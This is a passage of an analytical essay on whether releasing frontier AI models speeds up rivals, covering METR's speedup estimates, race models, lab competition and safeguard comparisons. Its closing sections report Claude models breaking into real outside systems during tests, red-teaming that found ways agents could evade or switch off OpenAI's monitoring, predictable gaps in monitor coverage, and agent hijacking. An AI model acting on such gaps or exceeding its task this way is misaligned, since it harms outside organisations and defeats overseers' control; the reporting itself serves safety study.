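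The interval understates the uncertainty because, as Brinsa points out, it covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of which models to include. When METR changed its assumptions about how difficulty is spread across the tests, it got estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate drops to 1.4 when models from other labs are included. To explain the drop, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, making the later rise look steeper than it was, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

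METR based its overall conclusion on both the hidden evidence and the index. Most of the team believed that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025. They said a true figure nearer 1.3 or 3 wouldn't surprise them. Mowshowitz reports that the team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so it is less likely that they read the evidence expecting a large number.

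METR listed reasons it might be wrong in either direction. The index favours tasks whose answers are easy to check, and progress on those may not carry over to open-ended work. Anthropic may also have improved unusually slowly from 2023 to 2025, which would make any later period look fast. But some of the growth rates METR saw had risen further in recent months, and the index has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' effects in the real world.

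#### How much of it is due to AI

METR was confident that Anthropic's speedup did not come from expanding its training compute faster than before. Its very uncertain guess was that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace doubled, that estimate would mean AI alone raised it to about 1.8 times its earlier level. Anthropic's staff had no agreed view on AI's share.

Other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. One Anthropic researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor behind the speed-up. Another said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but now tried far more ideas with AI. METR still gave AI most of the credit because, as Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, a burst of hiring, a store of new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration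 but would not explain why it has lasted so long. Most of the help comes from AI assisting researchers. METR heard that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, though staff described early signs of such contributions.

Anthropic's employees reported far larger effects on their own work. In informal Slack polls, they said that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive in October. METR considers this very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), because people answered with little effort, by clicking an emoji, and because a gain in one person's productivity does not raise the whole company's productivity by the same amount.

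A simple calculation shows how both figures could be true. Suppose that half the time between one model and the next goes on work that AI speeds up 12 times, and the other half on waiting for training runs that AI can't shorten. The whole cycle then takes

0.5/12 + 0.5 ≈ 0.54

of its former length, so the company moves about 1.85 times as fast. If AI sped up the first half only six times, the company would still move about 1.7 times as fast. Doubling everyone's productivity barely changes the total, because the waiting now takes up most of the cycle. Real companies have some ways around this limit. For example, researchers with time to spare could look for methods that need shorter training runs.

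METR's twofold figure is also not quite a research speed-up in the sense used here, because it compares Anthropic's present pace with its pace when staff already had some help from AI, and because some of the increase has causes other than AI.

### What carries over to a rival

A rival that buys Anthropic's best public model doesn't get the tools that Anthropic's own researchers use. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the company finished training three unreleased models between July and October, all better than any public model. In the Slack polls, staff reported about twice the gain from the best internal model that they had reported from Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. The polls are too imprecise to quantify the difference, but they suggest that much of the gain staff noticed in October came from a model customers couldn't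 buy.

The measured acceleration also depends on unreleased models. An earlier estimate, in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, was 1.7. METR got a higher figure because it added newer internal models to the data. Mowshowitz observes that with public models alone, someone could still argue that there was a single jump at Mythos and no lasting change in pace. The evidence for a twofold speed-up is therefore weaker for work with public models than for a lab's work with its private ones.

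Anthropic also has a lot of computing power to run its assistants. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but this doesn't show how much Anthropic gained by running many agents at once. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, guessed that AI companies use their models with something like 10,000 times more computing power than the public does. That would give Anthropic a big advantage over a small start-up, but a smaller one over another frontier lab, which can afford to run agents on a similar scale if the seller lets it buy enough access.

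Some of the benefit comes from the people and systems around the model. Anthropic's researchers can connect an agent to the company's own code and data, and they know which experiments are worth running. A rival has to build its own connections, and it may hesitate to send its training code to a competitor's servers, where the competitor could in principle read it. Claude Fable 5's classifiers would also block a rival from using the model for some of the tasks where it could help most.

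How much a released model helps a rival probably depends most on what the rival would use without it. OpenAI sells its own coding agent, Codex, and says it is making strong progress towards an AI researcher that could advance deep learning by March 2028. Like Anthropic, it has internal models that outsiders can't use. If one of them is as good at research as Anthropic's newest public model, OpenAI gains almost nothing by buying access to Anthropic's. A weaker developer has more to gain, but it could also buy access to a model from OpenAI or Google, or run an open-weight model on its own machines. The best open-weight models are only about four months behind the closed ones on Epoch AI's index.

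METR's lower estimate of 1.4, which is based on all developers' models together, is a poor measure of what developers other than Anthropic have gained. It includes Anthropic, and it doesn't distinguish between the help labs got from their own models and the help they got from a competitor's. METR's two explanations for the figure also concern how well the scores reflect ability. METR's survey of technical workers is better in one respect, because it includes people outside Anthropic, but respondents compared using AI with using none, whereas a rival that buys a new model is replacing an older one.

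For these reasons, the difference a released model makes to a rival is probably well below the 0.8 that METR's guess implies for AI's contribution at Anthropic. A better experiment would give some research teams the new model and others the best model already on the market, then compare their progress after a few months. Many developers now refuse to work without AI, which spoiled METR's second trial. This design might avoid that problem, because few developers would refuse to work with a slightly older model.

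### How much time a release saves

Even without a measured speed-up, one can calculate how much time a given speed-up would save a rival. The following example uses invented numbers and measures progress in "no-AI months", where one no-AI month is what the rival would achieve in a month without any AI help.

Suppose that the rival works at 1.3 times the no-AI pace with its own tools and would work at 1.6 times that pace with the released model. Without the release, it would build an equally good model itself in four months and from then on work at 1.6 anyway. The release therefore helps it for at most four months, and the extra progress over that time is

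4 × (1.6 − 1.3) = 1.2 no-AI months.

At the faster pace, the rival does 1.2 no-AI months of work in 1.2/1.6 = 0.75 calendar months, or a little over three weeks. Calculating when it catches up gives the same answer. It needs 4 × 1.3 = 5.2 no-AI months of work to match the released model, and at a pace of 1.6 this takes 3.25 months instead of four.

In general, let *u* be the rival's pace with the tools it would otherwise use, *v* its pace with the released model, and *T* the number of months until it would have an equally good model from somewhere else. Then the acceleration *a*, which goes into the inequality behind the five premises, is

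a = T(v − u)/v

*T* may depend most on when another lab releases an equally good model. Suppose a competitor releases one a month after the first lab does, and would have done so anyway. The rival could have switched to that model, so the first release gives it only 1 × 0.3 = 0.3 no-AI months of extra progress, or about 0.19 calendar months, which is less than six days. If the competitor's model had come out on the same day, the first release would have saved the rival no time.

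The table adds some other cases, also with invented numbers.

| Case | Pace without the release (*u*) | Pace with it (*v*) | Months the advantage lasts (*T*) | Extra progress, in no-AI months | Calendar months gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival matches the model itself | 1.3 | 1.6 | 4 | 1.2 | 0.75 |
| Another lab releases an equal model after a month | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.19 |
| Filters block part of the help | 1.3 | 1.4 | 4 | 0.4 | 0.29 |
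| Rival already has an equally good internal model | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rival has poor tools and no other supplier | 1.1 | 1.6 | 10 | 5.0 | 3.1 |

The last row is the worst case for the releasing lab, but it requires unusual conditions. The rival must be too far behind to build such a model itself soon, yet able to make good use of one. It must also have no other source for a model nearly as good. The small gaps between American labs should keep *T* short for most rivals. A lab that releases a model well ahead of everyone else's has more reason to worry.

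The first case assumes that the rival's own tools stay at 1.3 until it has a better model, but they would probably improve gradually. If its pace without the release rose steadily from 1.3 to 1.6 over the four months, the average difference would be 0.15, and the release would save it about 0.38 months, half as much as before. A shortage of computing power for experiments would also reduce the gain if 1.6 is how fast people can write and test code rather than how fast the whole lab can move.

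A small gain can become more important later. If the rival's pace depends only on how far its research has got, a gain of 0.75 months stays at 0.75 months on the calendar. But if its research eventually runs at three times the no-AI pace, being 0.75 months ahead of where it would have been amounts to 2.25 months of progress at the no-AI pace.

Releasing one model is also a different decision from releasing every model. If the lab's new models kept a rival at 1.6 instead of 1.3 for a whole year, the rival would gain 12 × 0.3 = 3.6 no-AI months, or 2.25 calendar months. But if the lab released a model every three months and a competitor matched each one after a month, the rival would have that advantage for only four months of the year and would gain 0.75 calendar months. Both totals leave out anything the rival learns through distillation, and they assume that the first lab's actions don't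 affect when the competitor releases its models.

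## How competition changes rivals' speed and caution

A release can change what rivals do even if they learn nothing from it and never use the model. A lab that sees a competitor pull ahead may put more staff and money into its next model, launch it sooner or spend less time testing it. So far, the estimates of time saved have not included these reactions.

If a rival hurries its research, it reaches a given capability sooner, which raises *a* in the inequality behind the five premises. Cutting tests works differently. A rival could reach the capability on the same day as before, so that *a* is zero, and still be more dangerous because it took less care. The inequality needs another term for this. Let *d* be the expected harm from precautions that a rival drops in response to the act. The lab should then hold back if

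a₁h₁ + d₁ + a₂h₂ + d₂ + … > G

Economic models explain why competing labs might move too fast or take too little care, but it is harder to show that one lab's release causes others to do so.

### Racing to the Precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes the race model that Bostrom later used in his analysis of openness. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

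In one model of an AI race, a team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a working AI and 0 if there is a disaster. It gets 1 − *e* if another team succeeds, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 the teams don't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 losing is as bad as a disaster. The number μ determines how much ability matters. When μ is small, the teams are almost equally able and the one that skimps most on safety wins.

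Suppose that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. With *n* teams, each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more than losing. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it has added ε to the chance of disaster. The teams stop cutting when the gain, εse/μ, equals the loss, ε/n. This gives

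s = μ/(en)

or complete safety if that number is above 1. The risk of disaster is 1 − s. Adding teams raises it, because each team is less likely to win and so has less to lose from its own carelessness.

The risk also depends on what the teams know. These results follow from the paper's formulas with e = 1 and μ = 2.

| What each team knows | Risk with two teams | Risk with five teams |
|---|---|---|
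| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows only its own capability cuts safety if it is weak, since it has little chance of winning otherwise. When everyone's capability is public, the leading team can work out how much safety it can keep without being overtaken. If it leads by Δ and chooses safety *s* (the probability of avoiding disaster), the second team would have to cut its own safety to s − Δ to overtake it, which would also be the second team's expected payoff. Letting the leader win would give the second team s(1 − e), where *e* is the share of the payoff a team loses when its rival wins. The second team therefore gains nothing by overtaking if *s* is at most Δ/e, so the leader chooses s = Δ/e. With e = 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader's safety is 0.3 and the risk of disaster is 70%.

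A release gives rivals information about a lab's capability, which moves the race towards the bottom row of the table. A leader that is far enough ahead can be completely safe and still win, but if the release also helps the second team catch up, Δ shrinks and the leader takes less care.

The strength of these effects varies. With five teams, public information adds almost nothing to the risk in this example. Halving enmity cuts the two-team risk under public information from 42% to 23%. Extra teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. At e = 0.5 and μ = 5, the risk is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five, because the winner among more teams is likely to be capable enough not to skimp on safety.

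### Why information can also help

The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose their level of safety once, while real labs watch each other for years and can change course. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and a disaster becomes possible whenever the more advanced firm gets ahead of it. If the danger is low compared with the profits, only racing is stable. If it is intermediate, the firms may either race or hold each other to a safe pace, and if it is high, racing is no longer stable.

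In this model, hiding capabilities makes restraint harder. A firm that keeps its progress secret until deployment can build a large lead before its rival can respond, so it is more tempted to break an understanding to go slowly. *Racing to Ruin* (2026), by the same economists, adds that when firms find out too slowly that a rival has stopped, both may keep racing until a disaster happens.

The two results about information are compatible. A leader in the 2013 model uses what it knows to calculate how much safety it can give up, while a firm in the 2026 models uses it to check whether its rival has slowed down too. Which effect matters more depends on whether labs would show restraint if their rivals did. A lab that stops releasing models but keeps training them may therefore add to the pressure on its rivals, who can no longer tell how far ahead it is.

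### Prizes, shared hazard and speed

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) builds a numerical model of a race between three labs. The race starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses a fixed share of its computing power for making models more capable. It uses 5% for safety research and the rest to serve customers. Finishing earlier improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab wipes out what all three have at stake.

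Going more slowly gives safety research time to catch up, although it also means spending longer with dangerous models. Let *V* be the amount by which one more month of delay lowers the cumulative hazard, which is the danger added up over the whole period. A racing lab accepts the month only if

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

*N* is the number of labs, *r* is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a head start improves a lab's odds, and π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. Gan uses three labs, a discount rate of 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5. With these values, a year's head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 2.5, and the threshold is 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month.

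If one rule set the same pace for all three labs, the threshold would be *r*, which is 33 times lower than when they race. The racing threshold is higher because each lab counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds and hopes to take the prize from the others. Under a common rule, the labs would count all the danger, and one of them would win the prize at any pace. The racing threshold rules out some very worthwhile delays. At full speed, a one-month delay by all three labs would cut the risk of catastrophe by about two percentage points, but no lab would gain by delaying alone.

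Gan calculated that racing labs would put half their computing power into capabilities and finish in 18 months, with a 75.0% risk of catastrophe. Under the common rule, they would put only 0.06% into capabilities and take 69 months. Gan also worked out what would happen if every lab had to spend more on safety.

| Safety share imposed on every lab | Capability research when racing | Risk when racing | Risk under coordination |
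|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (baseline) | 50% | 75.0% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 58.9% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

The labs offset part of the extra safety by racing faster. Reaching 4.1% takes both the larger safety share and a common pace.

These figures depend on assumptions and are not forecasts, so the direction of the result is more believable than its size. Gan took the 75% risk and the 18 months from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing labs would spend half their computing power on capabilities, then chose κ so that they would prefer to do so. If the full-speed risk is 25% instead of 75%, the risk under coordination is 3.8%, and the gap between racing and coordination falls from 69 percentage points to 21. Below a full-speed risk of about 12%, no value of κ reproduces the assumed race. Gan notes that median risk estimates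 in surveys of AI researchers are 5 to 10%, though those estimates aren't conditional on a rapid takeoff.

All three labs in this model have identical safeguards, so it can't test premise 3. The model is useful here because the labs learn nothing from each other, so any effect one lab has on another must come from incentives.

Gan also tried the opposite assumption, that every lab publishes all its capability findings immediately. Labs would then slow to the coordinated pace, since none could get ahead by working faster. This seems to conflict with Bostrom's fear that openness makes a race tighter, but Gan's result holds only if every lab publishes everything immediately. If one lab publishes while its rivals keep their findings secret, there is still a prize for being first. Gan also leaves out foreign rivals, who could read the findings too.

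### What happens when one lab slows down

Gan calculates that if one of the three labs cut its capability research to the coordinated share of 0.06%, the other two would cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The risk would fall from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction that would result if all three labs followed the same limit. If the one lab cut its share only to 10%, the others would stay at 46% and the risk would be 68%.

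The rivals respond so little because the added safety from the slower lab's caution, which everyone shares, doesn't change what each rival gains from another month of speed. The labs' decisions affect each other only through the contest for the prize. With one lab far behind, each of the others has nearly an even chance of winning, so each gains slightly less by hurrying. By Gan's formulas, their threshold for accepting a month of delay falls from 8.3% to about 7.5%.

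Near the starting point, rivals slow down in response to a small act of restraint only if the prize is worth more than N(N − 2) times what each lab keeps whether or not it wins, where N is the number of labs. For three labs the threshold is three times, which is exactly the prize in Gan's baseline, so a small change in one lab's pace has no effect on the others. With a smaller prize, they would speed up when it slowed down. The labs in Gan's model also can't change their pace during the race, so they can't reward restraint when they see it.

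Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) are more hopeful about restraint in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, which models firms dividing limited resources between speed and safety. If one firm convincingly commits to being more careful, its competitors should slow down too, according to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. The two models differ mainly on how far rivals would follow. This leaves open whether a lab should try this alone or press for rules that bind everyone.

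More important for premise 1, a lab that went slightly faster in Gan's baseline would not make its rivals go faster. The labs race because they want the same prize, and that would still be true if one of them skipped a release. Adding a competitor matters more. Going from two labs to three raises the share of computing power used for capability research from 11% to 50%, though much of this increase comes from Gan's assumption that each lab's share of the danger shrinks as labs join. The models therefore provide stronger support for the claim that competition speeds up the field than for the claim that any one release does.

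### Evidence from experiments and science

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people play a simplified race. In each round, a player could develop safely and move one step, or develop unsafely, move one and a half steps and earn a higher immediate payoff. Unsafe choices raised the player's own risk of a setback at the end, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a 20% chance of being the last.

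The researchers' preregistered predictions failed. Players were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns among 338 players. When an opponent had just chosen the unsafe option, a player's odds of doing the same were roughly 80% higher in the fullest analysis. Players who were behind also took more risks, but this was statistically significant in one version of the analysis but not in another.

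These patterns came from a search after the planned tests failed, so someone should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on them. Each player's recklessness also endangered only that player's own winnings, whereas an AI catastrophe would hurt everyone. Still, the finding about players who fall behind bears on whether a large lead makes followers give up, as some older models of research races predict. If the experiment is right, followers are more likely to take risks to catch up.

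Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, found good evidence from outside AI that racing lowers quality. They studied the Protein Data Bank, an archive of protein structures with objective measures of how well scientists did the work. Promising structures attracted more competition, and scientists finished them faster and to a lower standard. The pattern was weaker among scientists whose jobs put less weight on publishing first, as one would expect if the race caused the haste. AI developers face a similar pressure to finish first, though a poor protein structure is not a safety failure.

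Liu, Kang and Yang (2026), in *Racing to Release*, applied the same idea to Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. They looked at 66,935 models that developers had adapted from popular ones. Each extra month of delay after the original model's release was associated with about 3% fewer likes, though this could be partly because later models had less time to collect them. Even if releasing early does earn more likes, we can't tell from likes whether anyone skipped safety tests to release sooner.

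### How labs have responded to each other

ChatGPT came out on November 30, 2022, and Google responded by declaring a "code red". Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, warned that the chatbot could threaten the future of Search, according to Fortune (2025). Competition also affected companies without a search engine to protect. Even Anthropic, which was trying not to accelerate other developers, had stopped holding Claude back by March 2023, after those developers' releases narrowed the gap.

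Business Standard's *DeepSeek's AI model impresses, but OpenAI's Sam Altman promises better* reports that the unexpected strength of DeepSeek's R1 led Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to write in January 2025 that "we will pull up some releases". In the same message, he said the company would mostly continue with its research roadmap. Public evidence of a reaction to a rival is rarely this direct, but the planned change was to the dates of some releases, not the pace of research.

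OpenAI declared its own code red that December, after Google released Gemini 3. Altman moved staff and computing power to ChatGPT and delayed several other projects. GPT-5.1 had come three months after GPT-5, but 9to5Mac, citing The Verge, expected GPT-5.2 less than a month after GPT-5.1. When GPT-5.2 came out, Fidji Simo, who runs OpenAI's applications business, denied that it was a direct response to Gemini 3. In Fortune (2025), she said the code red had helped with the release but the company had been building the model "for many months".

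Both accounts can be true. A company can't train a frontier model in a few weeks, but it can decide in a few weeks to launch one that is nearly ready. An earlier launch gives the public and other rivals access sooner, but it doesn't mean that OpenAI itself reached the capability any sooner, so it isn't acceleration in the sense of premise 1. Launching early is more likely to cut into testing, since that is the work left once a model is trained.

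Moving staff to the next model could speed up research. As an invented example, suppose a code red makes a lab work 5% faster for three months. By the formula used earlier for research tools, the lab gains 3 × 0.05/1.05 ≈ 0.14 months, or about four days. If the extra effort lasted two years, the lab would gain more than a month. Brief scares are what the press can see, but they matter much less than a lasting change in how a company spends its money.

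#### Shortened testing

The main public evidence of reduced caution is an April 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups only days to assess the risks of its models, and that the work had become less thorough. Testers could take six months for GPT-4 in 2023. The newspaper relied on eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). One current tester called the change "reckless", as City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* reports.

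OpenAI foresaw this danger in its charter, which expresses concern about a competitive race "without time for adequate safety precautions" (quoted in Felstead, 2025, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*).

Eight sources are good evidence that OpenAI's testing got shorter, but weaker evidence of why. Competition is a plausible reason, since OpenAI was trying to stay ahead of Google, Meta and xAI. OpenAI could also have spent less time on each release because it was releasing smaller updates more often, or because better tools let it run the same tests faster, but these explanations fit badly with the claim that testing had become less thorough. Even if competition was the cause, it would be hard to attribute the change to one competitor's release. The report is more than a year and a half old, so it doesn't show how OpenAI tests its models now.

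### Telling a reaction from a plan

Frontier labs often release models within days of each other. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists six releases within about six weeks in early 2026. Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu released models around the Lunar New Year, when Chinese internet use peaks, and new models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google followed. The paper suggests labs expect their competitors to launch at that time and plan for it. If so, competition affects when labs release models even though no lab is reacting to another's release.

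Some clustering would happen even if nobody paid attention to anyone else. Suppose that a lab has four rivals and each releases a model every 60 days, on unrelated dates. The chance that at least one of them releases a model in the two weeks after the lab does is

1 − (46/60)⁴ ≈ 65%

When one lab launches a model a week after another, the timing is weak evidence that the second lab was reacting to the first. Labs may finish at similar times because they received the same new chips or adopted the same method.

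Spending is also hard to interpret. A company might buy more computing power in response to a rival, because its customers want more, or because its own research is going well. Data centres also take time to build, so a jump in spending this quarter may reflect a decision made last year. METR's finding about training compute is some evidence that competition had not set off a sudden surge in Anthropic's computing power.

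In a late 2025 survey of 272 experts, competition between developers or states tied for the highest average severity among 24 AI risks (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*). The survey had three rounds, so participants could see each other's reasons and revise their answers. They gave competition a 16.6% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years if nobody took extra measures. Catastrophic harm included financial losses above $100 billion, so the estimate covers outcomes far less severe than human extinction. Assuming practical measures were in place, experts still put five risks above 10%, but competition was not one of them. The survey covered expert opinion on competition as a whole, not on how much one lab's release changes another's behaviour.

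Internal records would be better evidence, because outsiders could compare the launch date, testing plan and computing budget a lab had written down before a rival's release with what it did afterwards. Surprises such as R1 would be the most informative cases, because a lab can't have planned for a release it didn't expect. If launch dates and testing times changed after surprises but not after expected releases, that would be strong evidence of a reaction. For now, the public record supports the claim that labs moved some launch dates by a few weeks in reaction to rivals, but it doesn't contain a reliable estimate of how much sooner any lab reached a new capability because a competitor's release had alarmed it.

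## What counts as comparable safeguards

However a rival gains speed, the case against helping it depends on the rival building a system about as dangerous as the lab's own (premise 2) and protecting that system less well (premise 3). Published safety policies are poor evidence of either, because a company can fail to follow a good policy or take sensible precautions without publishing them. Safeguards should be compared by how much harm they prevent.

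### The harm that remains

Let *H* be the expected harm from a system with no safeguards, and *e* the share of that harm that its developer's safeguards prevent. The harm that remains is

H(1 − e)

Two systems pose similar risk if their values of *H* are close. Their safeguards are comparable if about the same share of the harm, 1 − e, gets past them. Comparing *e* directly can mislead. Preventing 95% of the harm sounds close to preventing 99%, but it lets through five times as large a share.

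Comparing safeguards only makes sense between systems of similar ability. A small model with no safeguards may do less harm than a well-guarded frontier model because it can't do much.

Nobody can measure *H* or *e* directly for a catastrophe that hasn't happened. Developers can test single safeguards, such as a filter for questions about biological weapons, but a good result means little if some requests never reach the filter. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that a filter stops 99% of dangerous requests and that 10% of them bypass it. Then

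0.10 + 0.90 × 0.01 = 10.9%

of the dangerous requests get through. A filter that stopped 99.9% would lower this only to about 10.1%, so the lab would do better to close the bypass.

### Grades for nine developers

The broadest recent comparison is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. It covers nine companies and 37 indicators, using evidence gathered up to June 3 from public documents, test results and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven experts graded each company in six areas, deciding for themselves how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades. A C is worth 2.0 and an A 4.0. The table shows the overall results and the three areas most closely related to catastrophic risk.

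| Developer | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) | C+ | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 (C) | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (C) | C+ | C | D |
| Meta | 1.32 (D+) | D+ | C− | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 (D−) | F | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 (D−) | F | D− | F |
| xAI | 0.65 (F) | D− | D | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 (F) | F | F | F |
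| Mistral | 0.33 (F) | F | F | F |

If Anthropic makes the argument, these grades support premise 3 much better for DeepSeek or xAI than for OpenAI or Google. But OpenAI and Google most clearly satisfy premise 2. Chinese developers are still some months behind, so the relevant safeguards are the ones they will have when they reach a dangerous capability, and today's grades can only suggest what those will be.

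The index is also a rough guide to safeguards in the sense used here. Only 14 of the 37 indicators belong to the three areas in the table. Ten concern information sharing, and one of those records whether a company endorsed a public statement about superintelligence. No indicator specifically covers the security of weights. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out that the scores don't certify how safely a model performs in use.

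Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral didn't answer the survey, so some of their low marks may reflect secrecy more than carelessness. Moonshot, which makes the open-weight Kimi K3 and ran one of the largest distillation campaigns against Claude, isn't in the index.

### Security of weights and protection against misuse

RAND, an American research organisation, ranks the security of model weights on five levels. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic recommends that the whole industry reach the fourth. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* notes that Anthropic itself still used its less demanding ASL-3 standard in August.

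A developer that publishes its weights can no longer secure them. Weedon (2025) explains in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'* that the developer also loses the power to enforce safeguards, add new ones later or cut off a harmful user. Anyone who downloads the model can run it without the developer's filters and can train it further until it stops refusing dangerous requests. These safeguards do almost nothing to stop a skilled attacker. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data may work better, because the attacker then has to supply the missing knowledge.

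Labs with relatively good grades publish weights too. Weedon was writing about gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, two open-weight models that OpenAI released in 2025. OpenAI offered $500,000 in prizes for finding new weaknesses in them. Supporters of openness argue that such scrutiny makes AI safer. It can improve later models, but OpenAI can't recall copies people have already downloaded. The gpt-oss models were weaker than OpenAI's best, so premise 2 was doubtful for them. It is less doubtful for the best open-weight models of 2026, which are only months behind the frontier.

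Closed models can lose their protection by accident. In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) disclosed a lapse on the platforms where outside contractors rate and test Claude. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, from May 2025 to April 2026 the filters against biological weapons did not run on these platforms, which about 50,000 people used for around 133 million exchanges. The setting that switched off the filters also switched off the records of what they would have caught. Tests of the filters would not have revealed this bypass, however well the filters performed.

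Anthropic later had a Claude model search the exchanges for harmful biology, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate testing. Staff read those 62 and 30 of the test transcripts and found no clear misuse.

In a separate incident, a few contractors exploited a flaw to use models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, these models included Mythos Preview without its biological filters. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip and contained it within 90 minutes. The company now thinks its models posed a low risk in February, not the "very low" risk it reported at the time, and that undiscovered lapses are more likely than it had believed.

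No rival has published anything comparable about its own safeguards, according to The Next Web. Counting known lapses would therefore be a bad way to compare labs, because a lab that looks for and reports its mistakes would seem worse than one that does neither.

Government testers have also found weaknesses at OpenAI. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer. The testers at first thought that nobody could exploit the flaws. They then combined the flaws with a method of hijacking AI agents, and the whole attack worked about half the time. Testing each weakness separately would have made the product look safer than it was.

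### Alignment testing and internal monitoring

Alignment tests should reveal whether a model will do harm that nobody asked for. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests of hacking ability in which Claude models broke into other organisations' real computer systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected.

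Anthropic found three of the incidents in July by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed the fourth, from January, which staff found in August after gathering more transcripts for METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

Anthropic did not start looking until July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure, according to a letter from the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress. Anthropic told Congress that the incidents were best understood as a result of the misconfiguration, but later withdrew that account. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledged poor operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task.

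Internal monitoring matters because a lab's own staff use its strongest models before anyone else, often giving them wide access to the company's systems. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reports a three-week test of how well OpenAI monitors its agents. Rein works at METR and Kaufman at Redwood Research, both AI safety groups. OpenAI let them read its code and internal documents and interview about a dozen researchers and engineers. They found several new ways an agent could, in principle, avoid the monitoring or switch it off.

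CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system* reports an estimate that only about 75% to 94% of the agent traffic from OpenAI's stronger models was eligible for monitoring. If a monitor caught 90% of the harmful actions in the traffic it covered (an invented figure), it would catch roughly 68% to 85% of them overall, and fewer if an agent knew which traffic was not monitored.

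OpenAI says it has fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the testers haven't checked the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The findings describe the system as of July 21, and OpenAI was already expanding it.

Earlier in the year, Rein had spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's monitoring. METR (2026) reported that he found several new weaknesses there too, though none severely undermined Anthropic's main claims about the risk of sabotage. Although that sounds better than the OpenAI result, the two exercises don't establish which lab monitors its agents better, because they took place months apart and covered different systems.

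Anthropic's monitoring coverage is also uneven. According to Mowshowitz's account of the August report, the company checks much of what its agents do in the most common tools but only small samples of some other traffic. The company concedes that a model with enough awareness of its situation could predict some of the gaps. A second stage cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two of the evaluations it discarded most of the real problems.

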